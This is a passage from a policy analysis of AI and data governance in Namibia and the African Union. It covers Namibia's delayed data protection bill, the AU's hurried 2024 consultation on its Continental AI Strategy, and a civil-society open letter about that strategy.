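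Election by the community would make the worker more independent of the state but expose her to local pressure, for instance if the shopkeeper who collected the survey data was related to the headman. A sensible trial would pay elected workers from the levy in a few places, including a town, and publish the number and outcomes of the complaints they brought. Shilongo's proposal is detailed enough for such a trial but not yet for a statute.

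### The data protection law that has not arrived

Namibia has been working on a data protection law for about thirteen years. The ministry held a validation workshop on 22 and 23 August 2023, two months after Shilongo's essay. An official said there that the bill aimed to protect people's fundamental rights. Links reported that the workshop did little to address the concerns of IPPR and the Legal Assistance Centre, a public-interest law group.

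Deadlines have slipped since then. In August 2025 the information minister, Emma Theofelus, expected the bill to reach parliament the following month (van der Walt, *Data protection bill returns to parliament*). Links said at the time that the public had not seen the latest version. By January 2026 the ministry had finished its consultations and was ready to send the bill back to the Cabinet Committee on Legislation (CGTN, 2026). The committee then approved it and the government forwarded it to the justice ministry for further review, according to budget papers described in Kaira's *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament*.

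Theofelus was still speaking of "finalising" the bill later in 2026, according to ITWeb's *Namibia pushes cyber security reforms*. By early December there was no sign that parliament had passed it. Namibians therefore have to rely on the constitutional right to privacy and scattered provisions in other laws if a company misuses their data.

It is also doubtful that the bill would provide the redress Shilongo asked for. The law firm ENS summarised the 2023 version in *Securing Data Privacy* (2024). Under that version, anyone could complain, the Authority could investigate or arrange a settlement, and offenders could face fines, prison or both. Prison is a stiffer penalty than the fines Shilongo criticised, but it does not compensate anyone, and ENS mentions no right to damages. Mondaq's *More on the draft data protection bill* describes individuals as able to "seek remedies for misuse", which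 is more encouraging but could refer only to the complaints procedure. The bill that the government finally sends to parliament may differ from both descriptions.

Even after the bill passes, people could wait years for its full protection. Under the 2022 text, the minister chooses the date on which the law takes effect, and controllers then have a year to comply. The minister may extend this period by up to three more years for particular kinds of data or organisation. The vaccination company in the example might have until the end of the decade to make its records comply.

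Meanwhile the risks are growing. Namibia's cyber security response team recorded 103,085 threat incidents in the first quarter of 2026, ITWeb reported. The figure covers threats, not successful data thefts, so it doesn't measure how many people were harmed. The 2022 draft would at least require a controller to tell the Authority and the people affected when someone gained unauthorised access to their data, though IPPR found no penalty for failing to do so.

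### The readiness assessment and the missing strategy

Namibia completed its readiness assessment in 2025. Peters and colleagues, who work at the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology, list its main findings as a lack of regulation and curated data for AI, limited expertise and training, gaps in infrastructure, and low public awareness. 3G networks cover 92.7% of the population, but only 64.4% of Namibians use the internet. In 2023, 1,311 of the country's 2,004 schools had an internet connection. Electricity remains a basic problem in rural areas.

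The Namibia University of Science and Technology now offers the country's first bachelor's degree in AI, with support from the central bank. The degree should ease the shortage of engineers, but it will do less to increase the number of people who know where to take a complaint.

Much of the assessment's advice was not new. In 2022, IPPR had urged the government to speed up the data protection law, and a government task force on the "fourth industrial revolution" had recommended a national AI institute. An assessment that repeats old advice can still be useful if it gives officials evidence to take to the finance ministry, but it cannot do much about a bill that is stuck between government offices.

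The commission is developing the national AI strategy that should follow the assessment, but there was no sign that it had been adopted by early December 2026. Namibia has a National Digital Strategy for 2025 to 2028 and a national development plan that prioritizes AI, but both are broader documents.

The government has also been preparing an AI bill. The Speaker of the National Assembly, Saara Kuugongelwa-Amadhila, mentioned a draft in June 2025 alongside the data protection and cybercrime bills, according to The Brief's *Namibia finalising AI, data security laws* (2025). An AI law might eventually help the village by regulating the lender's software directly. But it would need a regulator, officials with technical skills and rules on personal data, all of which the data protection law is supposed to supply first. The advice to build on existing law is hard to follow in Namibia because data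 protection, a basic part of that law, is still missing.

The research commission has moved faster. On 23 September 2026 it opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute built around four gaps from its own assessment, according to *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026). The 2022 task force had wanted such an institute to coordinate research, encourage the use of AI, support new firms and develop expertise. These are reasonable jobs for a research body, but the task force's plan did not make the institute a regulator that could order a lender to explain its decisions.

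The institute could still try something like Shilongo's idea. Peters and colleagues describe plans for it to work with communities as well as universities and companies, and write that Namibia wants rural communities involved in all decisions about AI. The advisory committees they describe, on science, data and skills, rely on experts. Adding people who speak for data subjects to them would be an inexpensive first step. There is no evidence that Shilongo's essay influenced the institute or any of the government's other plans.

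In October 2026 the Cabinet told the information ministry and the prime minister's office to write an internal policy on civil servants' use of AI (Shiimi, 2026, *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants*). This is worth doing quickly, because officials can already paste a citizen's file into a chatbot and the policy needs no act of parliament. The policy could forbid this and let managers discipline anyone who did it. But an internal rule would not normally entitle the citizen to compensation, or even to be told that their file had been shared.

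## The African Union: the 2024 open letter and who gets to shape AI policy

The African Union wants Namibia and every other member state to write an AI strategy, and it produced its own in about five months. In July 2024 Shilongo helped to organise an open letter to the AU's heads of state about that strategy. The letter arrived after the AU had adopted the strategy, and a month later the organisers were still waiting for a reply. The episode somewhat supports her complaint that policymakers consult the public late and in a hurry.

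### From instruction to adoption

African communications ministers had approved an outline of the strategy in November 2023. On 14 and 15 February 2024 the AU's Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, endorsed the outline and told the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, to speed up work on the full text. The Commission then invited anyone interested to online consultations.

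In its notice for the sessions, *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024), the African Union promised a "consultative and participatory process". The sessions ran from 19 to 24 April and covered four themes: the opportunities of AI, its risks, the capabilities Africa needs, and cooperation. Each theme had a short introduction, a half-hour panel, an hour for questions and comments, and ten minutes to close. This gave the people of 55 countries about four hours in total to speak. They could also send written comments through online forms, but only until 25 April.

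The choice of themes also narrowed the discussion. A participant could easily suggest a use for AI in clinics, but there was no obvious place to argue, as Shilongo has, that AI should not come before basic healthcare. In a 2025 webinar talk listed by PAIRS (2025), a symposium on public participation in AI, Bobina Zulfa of Pollicy criticised the strategy's central aim of using AI for Africa's "development and prosperity", because it assumes that automation will drive the continent's growth. Once officials have settled an aim like this, the public can only comment on how to reach it.

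By 9 May, two weeks after the forms closed, the Commission had a draft ready for validation. Ministers endorsed the strategy unanimously at an online meeting from 11 to 13 June, which more than 130 ministers and experts attended, according to The Guardian Nigeria. The African Union's *Decisions* (2024) show that the Executive Council approved the strategy at its session in Accra on 18 and 19 July. It probably did so on the 18th, because AU commissioner Amani Abou-Zeid said on Friday 19 July that the council had approved it the day before, as reported in CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024).

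### A letter that came too late

Shilongo wrote MISA's *Open Letter to the AU Heads of State and Government*, dated 22 July 2024, with Irene Mwendwa, the executive director of Pollicy, and Tabani Moyo, the regional director of MISA. They asked heads of state to take full part in the coming AU Assembly and adopt the strategy there, along with its companion document, the African Digital Compact. They asked the chair of the Commission to stress how important it was for member states to carry out the AU Data Policy Framework, the AU's guidance on governing data. They also wanted the Commission and AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, to build better partnerships with civil society and African communities.

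The first request was out of date. The letter responded to the ministers' endorsement in June, but the Executive Council had since approved the strategy, and the AU treats that decision as the adoption. The organisers could have known this, because We Are Tech Africa (2024) had announced the Accra meeting in advance and Ghana's news agency reported the result on 19 July (Arthur-Mensah, in *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*). But the organisers follow African technology policy for a living, and in August they were still waiting for news of the Assembly. If they could not tell what stage the strategy had reached, most citizens probably could not tell either.

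The letter's point about implementation has held up better. It warned that carrying out the strategy nationally was "only a recommendation", so the results would depend on whether states turned it into binding policies. The Executive Council's decision confirms this, since it only "requests" members to support implementation. It also asks the Commission to hold an AI conference in 2025 and write further strategies for sectors such as health and farming. That part of the decision does not mention public participation, although the strategy asks the Commission to hold policy dialogues with a range of groups.

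The letter is polite to the point of flattery. Its signatories applaud the AU's "visionary leadership" and do not complain about the consultation or ask to see the text. The criticism came in August, in a follow-up essay by Shilongo, Pollicy and MISA. By then, close to 45 organisations and individuals had signed the letter, and the AU had not responded. In the essay, the three object to the short notice and to a consultation of only six days, and cite the AU's founding treaty, which makes popular participation one of the union's objectives. The 2021 consultation on the Data Policy Framework had been almost as short, but the AU had at least shared a draft with the public.

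The three authors were also disappointed in their international allies. Only two international institutions, Tech Global Institute and Mozilla, had offered support, and Shilongo was a Mozilla fellow at the time. In their essay, the authors ask whether the other institutions had come to accept limited participation as normal. Some had a simpler reason not to offer support. UNESCO, for example, had given the AU technical and financial help with the strategy, so it was unlikely to sign an open letter about it.

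According to the essay, several signatories had asked the letter's organisers for a copy of the adopted strategy, which means that some had praised a document they had not read. The AU's web page for the strategy is dated 9 August, more than two weeks after the letter. Shilongo and her co-authors accepted responsibility for "further normalising the lack of transparency" in AU policymaking. Their admission was honest, but it weakens the letter as evidence of what Africans thought of the strategy.

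Even the signatories had uneven access to the text. One signatory, Brookings Institution researcher Chinasa Okolo, had worked on the strategy as a consulting expert. Others included a union of content moderators, women's groups and several organisations from Cameroon, so the letter had some reach beyond English-speaking countries. By the essay's own account, the letter did not reach people who are offline. A longer consultation that mostly attracted organisations like those that signed would still have missed the farmers and market traders whose lives AI systems may affect.

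### What changed in the text

The African Union changed its AI strategy after the public consultation closed. In May, the executive summary of its *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) called for AI start-ups that conduct "human rights due diligence", which means checking in advance whether a product could harm people's rights, and that evaluate risks related to gender. The executive summary that the African Union adopted in July still calls for start-ups but leaves out these checks.

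Most of the smaller changes go the same way. The draft listed gender equality and freedom of expression among the things AI could promote, and the final summary drops both from that list. The summary also no longer names ethnic minorities among the groups at risk of discrimination, or racial stereotypes among the dangers of generative AI. The final strategy still has a section on gender equality, and the AU still promises attention to human rights in the summary, but the July summary would give a start-up more room to skip a rights check than the draft did.

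It is not clear who asked for these changes or why. The AU made them after the April sessions, so nobody could have objected to them there. The strategy's acknowledgements list more than forty contributors by name, nearly all from AU bodies, regional blocs, member states and UN agencies.

The AU also made information integrity and media literacy a separate area of action, which raised the total from fourteen to fifteen. MISA, a press-freedom group, had sent a submission in April, but it is unclear whether this influenced the change. The May draft already had a section on the subject, and UNESCO, which promotes media literacy around the world, was helping with the text.

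According to its text, the strategy builds on the April consultations and "reflects the aspirations of African people and stakeholders". Readers cannot check this without a record that links comments to changes. Research ICT Africa, Shilongo's former employer, made the same argument about global talks on AI in *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026), writing that participation alone does not guarantee influence and that policymakers should document how people's contributions shape decisions. For the AU, this could be as simple as publishing the draft, the comments and a reason for accepting or rejecting each main proposal.

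### The case for moving quickly

The AU can consult for longer when it wants to. In February 2024 AUDA-NEPAD released a draft white paper and roadmap on AI, separate from the Commission's strategy. According to AUDA-NEPAD's *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa*, more than fifty experts contributed, and the agency worked with the AU's advisory panel on emerging technologies. The agency then planned to spend several months collecting feedback through surveys, workshops and interviews, according to *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence* from IDRC, a Canadian development funder that supported the work.

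In *Tech Governance in Africa will Grapple with the Same Old Problems*, Shilongo calls this "perhaps the best example" of the AU's efforts to involve people. She is right that it gave them more time, and it also gave them a text to respond to. But it was not obviously more open to ordinary citizens. IDRC listed the expected contributors as policymakers, funders, big technology companies, academics and "others".

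The Commission had reasons to hurry. States were to negotiate a global agreement on digital technology at the United Nations Summit of the Future in September 2024. The Executive Council wanted African diplomats to arrive with a common position and to promote the AU's AI strategy in international talks, so a careful strategy published in 2026 would have come too late to help them.

*Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), which analyses 99 AU documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024, describes a broader reason. The AU acknowledges that about 590 million Africans lack electricity, but treats the shortage as a reason to act now, hoping that an ambitious policy will attract money and persuade governments to build what is missing. A government that waited until it had data centres and trained regulators might find that foreign companies had already set the terms, which is one of Shilongo's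 worries. Turobov also sees a danger in this approach, because most of the documents are not binding and a vision can become disconnected from the institutions that would have to carry it out.

This is a good argument for adopting a strategy early, but it does not justify keeping the draft from the public. The Commission could have posted the May draft on its website and invited comments until the ministers met in June, giving the public a month to respond without delaying anything. Wider support might also have helped with the problem Turobov describes, because a strategy that depends on voluntary action by 55 governments needs people in each country who know what is in it and will press for it.

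### Did policymaking become participatory in 2025?

Writing for herself, Shilongo predicted that AI policymaking in Africa in 2025 would "actually be participatory", and that the AU, its member states and their funders would take a more inclusive approach. She reasoned that AI raises economic, social and political problems at once, so governments would need everyone's help. This is a reason to involve more people, but it doesn't mean governments will, because officials often consult less widely when a subject is complicated.

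The best evidence in her favour comes from the five-year plan for carrying out the strategy. At least one outside coalition, the African Alliance for Access to Data, was able to comment in detail on the text of a draft, which many people who signed the 2024 letter could not do. Its *Data access essential for implementing AU's Continental AI Strategy*, published by mid-June 2025, quotes passages from the draft and suggests specific wording, including a call for states to pass or revise access to information laws so that more data of public interest becomes available. It is unclear whether the Commission accepted any of these proposals.

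The alliance has come closer to real influence with its guidelines on access to data, whose convenor is Guy Berger. The AU's human rights body was expected to adopt them in October 2026, according to Daily Maverick (2026). If it did, people outside government helped write an AU standard from the start.

The first Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the World Economic Forum held in Kigali in April 2025, was less encouraging. It was by invitation only and aimed mainly at companies and regulators, as Shilongo pointed out at a webinar she convened a few days earlier (Obia, in *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation*). Some civil society groups did attend, according to CIPESA's joint statement *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans* (2025). Mozilla, Pollicy and MISA helped to write the statement,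 whose 25 signatories still asked African leaders and the summit's organisers for meaningful public participation, decent jobs in AI and money for inclusive development.

The AU invited civil society to a high-level dialogue on AI in May 2025, with participants from more than 40 countries. In December it held a four-day workshop on three documents for carrying out the Data Policy Framework, including rules on sharing data and moving it across borders (MEA Tech Watch's *AU Advances Continental Data Governance Frameworks* (2025)). The workshop was meant to validate and finalise the documents, so it was probably too late for anyone to challenge their basic approach.

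By 2026, the people organising for more participation did not think Shilongo's forecast had come true. In the Social Science Research Council's *PAIRSx Africa 2026* (2026), the programme for the successor to her webinar criticises "participatory" practices at the AU and in African countries as often merely consultations or validation meetings, where the public gives opinions on decisions that others have already made. In CIPESA's *Stakeholders Call for Digital Transformation That Bridges Business and Digital Rights*, several Ugandan civil society groups similarly argue that the consultations on their national strategy did not reach enough rural communities, trade unions, young people and people with disabilities.

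The 2026 meeting was scheduled for 4 May in Lusaka, alongside RightsCon, a large international summit on digital rights. Zambia's government halted RightsCon while delegates were already travelling. *Censored in Lusaka* (Heard, 2026) reports that the government said it needed fuller disclosure of information, while the organisers blamed Chinese pressure. The decision also stopped planning sessions for the data access guidelines. A better AU consultation procedure would be little help to groups that cannot safely meet in a member state.

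### Shilongo's project on civil society

Shilongo's fellowship project at Mozilla tries to deal with part of this problem by supporting civil society organisations that want a say in how governments carry out the Continental AI Strategy and the Data Policy Framework. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the project includes research to inform data laws in several countries, technical help for groups during open consultations, and public input "nodes" through which civil society could influence policy. She has also been thinking with colleagues about public deliberations on AI. By early December 2026 there was no sign that she had published the project's findings.

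The technical help is probably the easiest part to get right. A women's group with five days to answer the AU will write a better submission if somebody has already explained the draft and worked out which clause to change. The nodes are harder to judge, because Mozilla does not explain who would run them or why a ministry would listen. The Innovation for Policy Foundation has been working with AUDA-NEPAD on an online platform for citizens, which might provide one such channel and would also partly meet the third request in the 2024 letter.

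Either channel could collect thousands of comments without changing anything. Speakers at Shilongo's webinar warned of "participation-washing", in which companies or governments use public involvement to make a decision look legitimate. A node would be more useful if it could obtain drafts before validation and publish what officials did with the comments. In 2024, such a node could have asked the Commission, before the ministers met, why it wanted to remove human rights checks for start-ups.
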